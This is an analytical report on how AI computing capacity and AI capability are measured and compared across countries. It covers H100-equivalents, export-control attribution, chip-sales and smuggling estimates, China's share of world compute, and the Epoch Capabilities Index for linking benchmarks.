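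The numerical precision, in bits, at which computing capacity is counted can matter a great deal for comparisons between countries. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by a Washington think tank, estimated how much AI computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips produced in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The United States would gain 21 times as much as China if Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran at 8 bits, and 49 times as much if they ran at 4, because Blackwell chips have a fast 4-bit mode and Huawei's chips do not. IFP preferred the 8-bit comparison for most purposes because it had no evidence that leading companies were training large models at 4 bits. That could change within a few years, and a standard that permanently fixed the number of bits would then give the wrong comparison.

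### What peak speed leaves out

A chip's peak speed is a fair guide to its performance in training, where calculation is usually the bottleneck. It is a much poorer guide to inference (running a finished model to answer users), because the chip then often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. To produce each fragment of text for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it produces at most 48 fragments a second. Each fragment takes about two operations per parameter, so the chip performs at most about 6.7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak. Operators can get much closer to the peak by serving many users at once, because the chip then reads the parameters once for all of them,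 but memory often remains the limit. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but much more and faster memory. It therefore counts as one H100-equivalent, although it is clearly better for inference.

Counting capacity at peak speed also leaves out networking and software. Ten thousand H100s in one building, with fast links between them, can train a large model together. That would be hard if they were spread across a thousand universities, but the total would be the same. IFP reports that Huawei's chips run on software that is prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters, so a count at peak speed probably overstates China's capacity.

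The right conversion rate between chips depends on the task. Nvidia advertised its Blackwell chips as 30 times as good as the H200 for inference. After adjusting for prices and for the favourable conditions Nvidia had assumed, IFP found near parity on many tasks and an advantage of up to fivefold on the tasks that suited Blackwell best. Reporting memory capacity and bandwidth (the speed at which chips can read their memory) alongside H100-equivalents therefore seems more honest than combining everything into one number.

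National capacity doesn't depend on utilisation, the share of its peak that a chip delivers over time, so an idle chip adds as much as one that runs day and night. This is reasonable, since a closed factory still has a capacity, but the figure doesn't measure how much computing anyone has done. To measure that, statisticians would need to count operations over a period. The EU's threshold for training compute is a number of operations, which a company can reach with a few chips over a long time or many chips over a short time.

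Estimates of capacity also depend on whether retired chips are subtracted. Epoch AI adds up sales without subtracting them, and argues that this makes little difference while sales grow so quickly. Simple arithmetic supports this. If sales double every year and chips last four years, only about 6% of all the capacity ever sold is out of service. But if sales stayed flat for ten years, 60% of it would be. A statistical office that left out retirements would therefore be nearly right during a boom but would overstate capacity more and more once sales levelled off. The size of the error would then depend heavily on how long chips last, and Epoch AI's range for the typical lifespan is wide, at three to six years.

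### Sold, delivered, installed, running

A chip counts as sold when its manufacturer books the revenue. Nvidia does this on delivery to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The server then goes to a data centre, where technicians install it and switch it on. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts operating one and a half to six months after the revenue is booked.

If the total number of chips sold doubles every year and chips start running six months after they are sold, only 71% of them are running at any given time. With a delay of a month and a half, the share is 92%. If one country counts chips when the manufacturer books the sale and another counts them when they start to run, the six-month delay could make the first appear to have 40% more capacity than the second when the two are equal. Neither count includes unsold chips in a manufacturer's warehouse,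 although a government worried about hidden stocks might care about them.

People also mix up stocks and flows. A stock is the amount that exists on a date, and a flow is the amount that arrives or leaves over a period. IFP's 21-fold American lead compares flows, because it covers only chips produced in 2026. Suppose one country begins a year with 100,000 H100-equivalents and adds 210,000, while another begins with 50,000 and adds 10,000. The first leads 21 to 1 in new chips and about 5 to 1 in total capacity at the end of the year. Newspapers could report either number as the gap between the two countries.

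An office that collects both can check one against the other:

closing stock = opening stock + chips arriving − chips leaving − chips retired

If the closing stock is higher than the right-hand side, the office has missed some arrivals or counted something twice. The check only works if all four numbers refer to the same stage, so a country has to count either delivered or running chips consistently.

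### One data centre, three countries

Suppose an American company builds a data centre in Malaysia, fills it with 10,000 H100s, and rents all of them to a Chinese firm. Statisticians would assign the 10,000 H100-equivalents to Malaysia if they counted capacity by location, to the United States if they counted by ownership, and to China if they counted by use.

The world total is correct under any of these rules if every country uses the same one, but not if each picks the rule that suits it. If Malaysia counted by location, the United States by ownership and China by use, the same 10,000 chips would be counted three times. If China counted by location, Malaysia by ownership and the United States by use, the chips would not be counted at all.

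The residence rule in national accounts, which credits production to the country where the producer operates, would normally give the same answer as location. The American company would run the site through a Malaysian subsidiary, whose output adds to Malaysia's GDP, and the rent would be a Malaysian export of services to China. The two answers could differ if the American company put its servers in somebody else's building and managed them from Virginia, without Malaysian staff or a subsidiary. National accountants might well then treat the chips as belonging to an American resident. Counting chips by location avoids that question because it depends only on where the chips are.

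Ownership is also hard to assign, because outside investors often have a stake in a data centre or a lender holds it as collateral. Epoch AI, which publishes estimates by owner, says it attributes ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. It credits rented chips to the cloud company and does not track which country they are in. In the Malaysian example it would credit the American parent, whereas the residence rule would credit the subsidiary. The SNA's separate category for foreign-controlled companies could reconcile the two.

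The country of use is the hardest to define. If the Chinese firm signs its contract through a subsidiary in Singapore and uses the chips to run a shopping app for customers in Brazil, the user could be Singaporean, Chinese or Brazilian. A strict residence rule would assign the use to Singapore, where the tenant operates, while a rule based on the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, would assign it to China.

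Attributing computing capacity is hard even for experts studying a handful of companies. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers use, and had to decide whether to count the computing used when a cloud company runs a developer's model for the cloud company's own customers. Anthropic pays for this computing and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it. OpenAI had a different arrangement with Microsoft, so Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI probably leaves it out, though it might be as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI therefore treats two similar activities differently because the companies account for them differently. National statistics would have the same problem with thousands of companies.

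### A law that depends on the user

Who uses a chip used to make little practical difference, at least in American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese firm that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one abroad.

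The US controls of 2022 concerned shipments to China. From November 2023, companies headquartered in China needed a licence even for chips they wanted to install in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The focus of the law had shifted from the chip's destination to its recipient. In January 2025 the US government also introduced national quotas, which it never enforced. They allowed most countries 790 million TPP each, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

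A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 abolishes the quotas and takes account of who uses the computing capacity. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. An operator that takes on a Chinese tenant after the chips arrive may also need a licence. Operators that already had such tenants when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

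The licence rules for the data centre in Malaysia use all three ways of assigning capacity, by location, owner and user. Malaysia is one of five countries that now need a licence for advanced chips because the chips might be diverted, so the location alone would require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with an American parent if they meet certain reporting conditions, so the data centre's ownership removes that requirement. But its Chinese tenant rents 158 million TPP, 13 times the threshold, so a licence is required after all. The rules also consider what the tenant does with the chips, and it would not need a licence if it used them only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

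An ultimate-parent test can assign computing capacity to a surprising country. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* pointed out that the abandoned 2025 rule, which used a similar test, would have treated the Swedish carmaker Volvo as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it. A statistical office that used residence would count the chips Volvo rents under Sweden. Both classifications are valid, but anyone who used Swedish statistics to judge how much computing power Chinese-owned firms can access would get the wrong answer.

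The rule relies on data about who rents computing, which is the scarcest kind. Customs papers record chips that cross a border, and a company that buys a billion dollars' worth of them has to report the spending in its accounts. Rental contracts are private, and the customer can change from one week to the next while the chips stay where they are. BIS gave no figure for the computing involved when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Epoch AI's figures for Chinese owners leave out computing rented from foreign clouds, and its figures by user cover five developers, none of them Chinese.

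The rule may produce better data, because exporters and data centres must now investigate their customers, including indirect ownership from the listed countries. A regulator could pass those records to a statistical office, but they would have a gap just below the threshold. A Chinese firm that rented 700 H100s in each of twenty unconnected data centres would have 14,000, and none of the data centres would need a licence because of these rentals. The firm could hardly train one large model on chips this scattered, but it could serve many users. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to these customers from the rest.

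### Which definition for which use

No combination of unit and country suits every purpose. The following choices seem the most sensible.

| Purpose | Unit | Country | Which chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning national capacity | H100-equivalents, with memory alongside | Location, plus what residents rent abroad | Running |
| Planning the electricity grid | Megawatts for the whole site | Location | Installed |
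| National accounts | Money | Residence | Purchased |
| Export controls | TPP | Ultimate parent of the user | Available to the user |
| A treaty limit | Chips by model, converted at agreed rates | Location | Delivered, including those in storage |

The treaty row counts stored chips because an operator can install them within weeks. It assigns capacity by location because a government can open buildings on its own territory to inspectors, but not a data centre that one of its companies rents abroad. However, a party to the treaty could stay under its limit at home and rent more capacity from a country that had not signed. Closing this loophole would require a second count by use, which would be much less reliable.

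Statistical offices could work out most of the table, rather than choose one row, by asking each data centre how many chips of each model it has, how many are running, who owns them and who rents them. If 4-bit training becomes normal, or the H100 is no longer a familiar reference in ten years, an office with records by model can recalculate every earlier year at the new rate, which it couldn't do from a total in H100-equivalents alone.

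## What do existing counts of computing capacity show and miss?

All existing counts of AI chips are indirect. Researchers and officials infer them from the chips that cloud companies advertise, the revenue that chipmakers report, the large clusters that become public, or the goods that cross a border. Each method misses different chips, which is one reason published figures for China's share of the world's computing capacity range from about 5% to 15%.

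### Chips for rent

The OECD's cloud count comes closest to official statistics. The current version queries cloud providers' public interfaces and covers availability zones, each of which contains one or more data centres. These zones are smaller than the cloud regions covered in the 2023 pilot.

The OECD sorts chip models into four tiers. Top-tier chips can train AI models, fine-tune them (adapt a finished model to a particular task) and run them. Second-tier chips can fine-tune and run models, third-tier chips can only run them, and fourth-tier chips are unsuitable for AI. The OECD gives each zone the tier of its best chip.

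Suppose one country has a single zone with 50,000 H100s, and another has three zones with eight A100s each. The A100, the H100's predecessor, is about a third as fast. All four zones are in the top tier, so the second country leads by three to one in a count of top-tier zones, even though the first has more than 6,000 times as much capacity in H100-equivalents. Better queries wouldn't solve this problem, because the providers' public interfaces don't show how many chips each zone has.

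The count also leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and Huawei for now. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave alone had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Comparing the pilot with the current version doesn't measure growth, because the pilot counted regions and the current version counts zones. The published list of chips also mistakenly puts Google's TPU v3 in both the first and the second tier.

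### From revenue to chips

Chipmakers know how many chips they sell but rarely say, so Epoch AI works back from their accounts. AMD, for example, reports revenue for its data-centre division, which sells ordinary server processors as well as AI chips. The division took in $4.34 billion in the third quarter of 2025. As You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain, AI chips probably brought in 35–50% of this, or roughly $1.5–2.2 billion. One of AMD's newest AI chips, the MI350X, cost $22,000–25,000. If AMD had sold no other AI chip that quarter, the lowest and highest estimates would be:

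$1.5 billion ÷ $25,000 = 60,000 chips

$2.2 billion ÷ $22,000 = 100,000 chips

AMD sold several models at different prices, so the researchers also had to estimate each model's share of sales. They run the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, then publish the median and a range that contains 90% of the results. According to Epoch AI, the top of most of these ranges is about twice the bottom.

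The estimates for Nvidia are better because Nvidia reports more. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives quarterly figures that add up to about 889,000 H100s and H200s for 2023. If the quarterly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is between roughly 810,000 and 990,000. If they have a common cause, they add up, and the range is 750,000 to 1,050,000. The wider range is probably more realistic, since a mistake about average prices would tend to affect several quarters.

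There is much less evidence for other companies. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's Trainium chips. Two data-centre campuses held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips around the beginning of 2026, which You and colleagues judged to be about half of all those in use. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, whereas You and colleagues settled on 800,000. They suspect that the official figure covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. According to a note in the dataset, the error ranges for Huawei's unit counts are "relatively unprincipled" and should not be taken too literally.

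Component supply offers a partial check on all these figures. Every advanced AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and specialised packaging, which only a few companies supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a comparison between the components needed for the estimated number of chips and industry estimates of supply. If the chips needed more memory than the world's factories produced, the sales estimates must be too high. This is a rough version of the balancing checks in national accounts. It can reveal an error in the world total, but not in any one country's share.

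In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributed around 5 million to Google, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. That figure is already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total would have reached about 40 million by the end of September. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter, about half the TPU capacity Google had at the end of 2025.

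### From chips to owners

Epoch AI then estimates who bought the chips. Nvidia says that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one buys. Its list of direct customers doesn't help much, because many are server assemblers, often in Taiwan, that pass the chips on. Epoch AI therefore starts from financial analysts' estimates of each company's share and adjusts them until they fit both Nvidia's disclosures and the companies' own capital spending. For example, Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025 that Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11% to about 13%. It also adds 3–6% to the largest buyers' chip counts because they pay less per chip.

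One company, CoreWeave, has disclosed enough to check the result. It publishes the electrical capacity of its data centres, and until the end of 2024 it also published its number of chips. Epoch AI used these figures and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to estimate that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Multiplying CoreWeave's capacity in megawatts by the computing power per megawatt at another large site gives 734,000, which is 6% less. Few other companies disclose as much.

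Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The figures give much less detail about other owners. Roughly a quarter of the computing power from Nvidia chips is in a mixed category of smaller cloud companies and buyers whose shares Epoch AI can't separate. The category includes many projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", which governments promote and companies usually own. Many countries' entire capacity may therefore be in this category.

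Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that two companies' error ranges can overlap even when it is clear which has more chips. Suppose Nvidia sold between 8 and 12 million chips, and company A bought 20% of them and company B 15%. A then has 1.6 to 2.4 million and B has 1.2 to 1.8 million. These ranges overlap, but A has more whatever the total was. Shares are often more reliable than absolute numbers for this reason.

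### Clusters that become public

Another approach is to list individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses a dataset of large AI clusters that records their chips, owners, power needs and countries. Unlike sales figures, such a list can show where chips are. But the dataset captures only an estimated 10–20% of what it sets out to cover, and its clusters are not a random sample, because researchers can add a cluster only if there is public evidence of it, such as an announcement or a report.

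The Top500 list of supercomputers has a similar weakness, because owners choose whether to take part. It also ranks machines by a test that uses 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use far less precise 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A machine with an excellent Top500 score may therefore be mediocre for AI.

Low coverage harms some findings less than others. If the dataset captured 15% of clusters in every country, each country's share would still be right. But the shares can be badly wrong if coverage differs between countries, and more data won't help unless it evens out the coverage.

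### What governments collect

Governments can compel companies to answer, but so far their surveys mostly cover energy. EU rules adopted in 2024 require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report details such as floor area, installed power, and electricity and water use to a European database every year. Epoch AI allows about 1,470 watts for an H100 and the equipment around it, so 500 kilowatts is enough for about 340 H100s. The scheme covers quite small AI sites, but the 2024 rules don't require operators to report how many AI chips a site has.

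The US Energy Information Administration surveys a sample of commercial buildings every few years about their floor space and energy use. It also collects electricity sales figures from utilities, which generally group data centres with shops or factories as commercial or industrial customers. The energy figures from both are as hard to convert into computing power as megawatts are.

China publishes national totals of computing power in exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second). In October 2023 its ministries set a target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025, of which 35%, or 105 exaflops, was to be "intelligent" computing, broadly the kind used for AI. How many chips that represents depends on how many bits are used to store each number in the calculations. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but only about 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit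 arithmetic. The 105 exaflops are therefore equivalent to about 106,000 H100s if measured at 16 bits, or nearly 1.6 million if measured at 32 bits.

Customs records cover almost every country, and most AI chips cross at least one border. The records' main limitation is that customs offices worldwide share a set of six-digit product codes, which officials drew up long before anybody needed to separate AI chips from others. Code 854231 covers processors and controllers of every kind, from an H100 to the chip in a washing machine. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses this code as a stand-in for AI chips and finds world imports of $304 billion in 2023, most of which must have been for other purposes. The World Trade Atlas warns that the codes can't isolate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. Published summaries often use even broader categories. A monthly release from Malaysia's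 statistics department, DOSM (2026), reports a rise of 8.9 billion ringgit in imports of electrical and electronic products, which include televisions.

AI chips also usually travel inside servers, which have different trade codes, so chip import figures can be misleading. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, shows that the United States reports only $40 billion of chip imports, about 3% of the world total, although it uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips, because many of them arrive inside phones, computers and dishwashers.

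Researchers can learn much more from the customs codes for chips and servers by combining them with what they know about prices and production. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI computing power has gone since 2022. It estimated that the United States had 72% and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The ownership data can't provide this breakdown by location.

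### Checking exports against imports

When goods are traded, customs offices in the exporting and importing countries should both record the same shipment. Statisticians call these paired figures mirror statistics. If the figures disagree, at least one is wrong or the two offices follow different rules.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz writes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that one would expect this gap if smugglers had moved more than $3 billion worth of chips. The motives also fit, since a smuggler in Malaysia has good reason to hide the destination from officials there, while the buyer has less reason to lie to Chinese customs because selling the chips in China is legal.

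Such gaps can also have innocent explanations. Exporters usually record the destination they know about, whereas importers usually record the country where the goods were made. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through a dealer in Singapore might therefore appear as a Malaysian export to Singapore and a Chinese import from Malaysia. Import values also normally include freight and insurance, though these could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how much smuggling took place.

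If the whole $3.2 billion Malaysian gap were smuggled chips, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate uses the same rate as Epoch AI's conversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors in the United States have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting those servers.

Mirror statistics can also supply data that a country doesn't publish in detail. In 2025, journalists used Taiwan's export records to estimate what Malaysia was buying. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported imports of $6.45 billion in the first four months of the year, more than the $4.88 billion for the whole of 2024. The headline referred to Nvidia's chips, but the article's Taiwanese figure for March covers "computer systems", which can contain other companies' chips or no AI chips at all.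 The records also couldn't show whether the machines stayed in Malaysia, where companies were building many data centres.

The method fails if the sender and the buyer give customs the same false description. In October 2026, Malaysian officials intercepted servers with AI chips worth $12.2 million on their way from one Asian country to another. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the sender had declared them as electric components. If the buyer had also declared them as electric components, the trade figures for servers would have shown no gap.

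### Estimating what smugglers hide

Estimates of smuggling need more than customs data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate, combines two methods and concludes that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method of estimating how many chips have been smuggled into China starts with accusations, in indictments and the press, that particular chips were diverted. These add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some accusations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 if they catch 80% of the trade, 400,000 if they catch 25%, and a million if they catch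 10%. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method starts with sellers in China. Epoch AI multiplies a rough estimate of the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its median estimate is 700,000. The dealer figures come partly from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

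The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. Both use some of the same press reports, and five of the cases appear in both. Epoch AI's combined range is narrower than either method's own range, which would be justified only if the methods' errors were mostly unrelated. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Two cases, Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of accusations. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia's auditors could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said that "substantially" all of them had been found in visits to more warehouses, but gave no number. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Removing Megaspeed would reduce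 the total in the list from about 280,000 H100-equivalents to 170,000, so an audit of one company can greatly change the evidence for a national figure.

More recent evidence mostly points to higher numbers. Grunewald cites a report that one set of deals moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, although some may be the same chips as in the Megaspeed case. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips in six months of government records. It thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the documents. In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If that figure refers to computing equipment, it is equivalent to about 1 million H100s, or 1.8 million if all the chips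 were GB200s. This is well above Epoch AI's median, but the figure was published nearly a year after Epoch AI's cut-off, and some of the chips may have arrived since.

Smuggling figures often lose their units when people repeat them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 physical chips, the unit Tavenner uses, or 660,000 H100-equivalents. Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. A reader who didn't check the units could easily mistake Tavenner's figure for confirmation of Zakaria's.

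### China's share: 5% or 15%?

The following estimates of China's share all use data from Epoch AI, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. They differ mostly because they count different things.

| China's share | What it covers | Unit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Chips owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled ones | H100-equivalents | End of 2025 |
| 11.5% | The same ownership data | Gigawatts | About the end of 2025 |
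| About 10% | Chips that ended up in China, including its own | Computing power, from customs and production data | 2022 to 2026 |
| 15% | Known clusters in China | Peak speed | May 2025 |

China's share is 11.5% when capacity is counted in gigawatts and 5% when it is counted in H100-equivalents. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* explains that China's chips use more electricity for the same computing power, which makes its share look larger in gigawatts. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's weakened H20, an extreme case, has 15% of an H100's speed but draws 57% as much power, so it uses almost four times as much power per operation. For China's chips as a whole, the two shares imply that each H100-equivalent takes more than twice as much power as elsewhere. The gigawatt share is therefore suitable for planning an electricity grid but not for judging how large a model China could train.

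The 15% figure comes from the dataset of clusters. Epoch AI reported that the United States had about three-quarters of the known clusters' performance in May 2025 and China was second with 15%. Part of the gap between 15% and 5% may reflect a real change, because China's share fell over time. Some clusters in the dataset may also contain smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out. But uneven coverage alone could explain the whole gap.

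The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such data give only a lower bound for China, because they include only verified systems. This is true of the amount of computing power, but China's share can be too high if researchers find a larger fraction of its computing power than of other countries'. Suppose China has 1,000 units and the rest of the world has 19,000, so that China's share is 5%. Researchers find 300 of China's units and 1,700 of the others, which is 10% of the world total and within the dataset's estimated coverage. They have missed 700 of China's units, but China's share of what they found is 300 ÷ 2,000, or 15%, three times its true share.

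Others who repeat the number tend to leave out these caveats. In early 2026, *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the Japanese bank MUFG, put the United States' share of global computing power at 75% and China's at 15%, and labelled the figures estimates for 2025–26. It did not mention that shares this size came from clusters known in May 2025, or that the dataset covered a small fraction of the world's capacity.

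Estimates of China's share also depend on whether they include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 was about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, and including it would raise China's share from just over 5% to about 8%. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range would give shares of about 6.5% and 12.5%. The customs-based figure of 10% probably includes some smuggled chips, because a server that a Chinese importer declares correctly will appear in China's import data even if it left Malaysia illegally.

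Hong Kong also complicates the count because it is a separate customs territory. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That is about 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have reached the mainland since the US government began to allow such sales in December 2025. Counting Hong Kong as part of China could therefore increase the number of legally imported H200s sixteenfold.

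The shares in the table exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers, and expresses hope that officials have a credible secret estimate. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the computing power available to China. If so, and if legally owned chips are still about 5% of the world total, Chinese companies have access to nearly 10%.

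## Can different capability tests be put on one scale?

Unlike computing capacity, AI capability has no natural unit. Benchmark scores alone don't form a statistical series, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and soon stop distinguishing between new models.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, is one example. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier as recently as early 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88%, but on a second version of the tier, so the two models may not have faced the same problems.

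A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, and the best models score badly again. If a statistical office reported the best score on whichever benchmark was most popular at the time, its figures would show AI improving, getting much worse and then improving again, even if the models only got better.

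Comparisons between countries have the same problem. If one country's best model scores 60% on one benchmark and another country's best model scores 40% on a different one, nobody can tell from those scores which model is more capable.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Schools have long needed to compare students who sat different exams. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for this purpose, estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

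expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Model capability and benchmark difficulty are on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model 20 points above it should score 88%. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, the same increase takes about 35 points.

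Suppose three invented models take two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50% | not tested |
| Birch | 88% | 27% |
| Cedar | not tested | 50% |

Ash scored 50% on the easy benchmark, and Cedar scored 50% on the hard one. The scale has no natural zero, so we can set Ash's capability at 100. Because Ash scored 50%, the easy benchmark's difficulty is also 100. Birch scored 88% on that benchmark, which puts it 20 points above Ash, at 120. But Birch scored only 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 10 points higher than Birch's capability, at 130. Cedar scored 50% there, so its capability is also 130. Cedar is therefore 30 points more capable than Ash, and we would expect it to score about 95% on the easy benchmark.

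The comparison depends on Birch. Without Birch, the hard benchmark's difficulty could be 130 or 90, and Cedar could be much better than Ash or somewhat worse. A comparison using real data needs far more overlap than this, because the slopes are also unknown.

An error in the linking model's score affects every model placed on the scale through it. If Birch's developers had trained it on the easy benchmark's questions, raising its score from 73% to 88%, the calculation would give Cedar 130 instead of the correct 120, even though nobody had tampered with Cedar or the hard benchmark.

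Scores near the maximum also make poor links, because a small change in the score moves a model a long way on the scale. If Birch had scored 98% on the easy benchmark, it would be 39 points above Ash, and if it had scored 99%, 46 points. One lucky answer in a hundred would therefore move both Birch and Cedar by seven points. Near 50%, one percentage point moves a model by only 0.4 points. To limit this problem, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

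### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible model and benchmark pairs had no score. The calculation doesn't use release dates or figures for computing power, so it doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better. The results still showed the best models improving steadily, each year by about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

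The paper also found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024. However, the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, which weakens this evidence.

The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once fixed the Celsius scale. These two models have no error range. Every other model's range describes its position relative to them. The following scores are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

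| Model | Developer's country | Release | Score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 157 | 155–160 |

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year.

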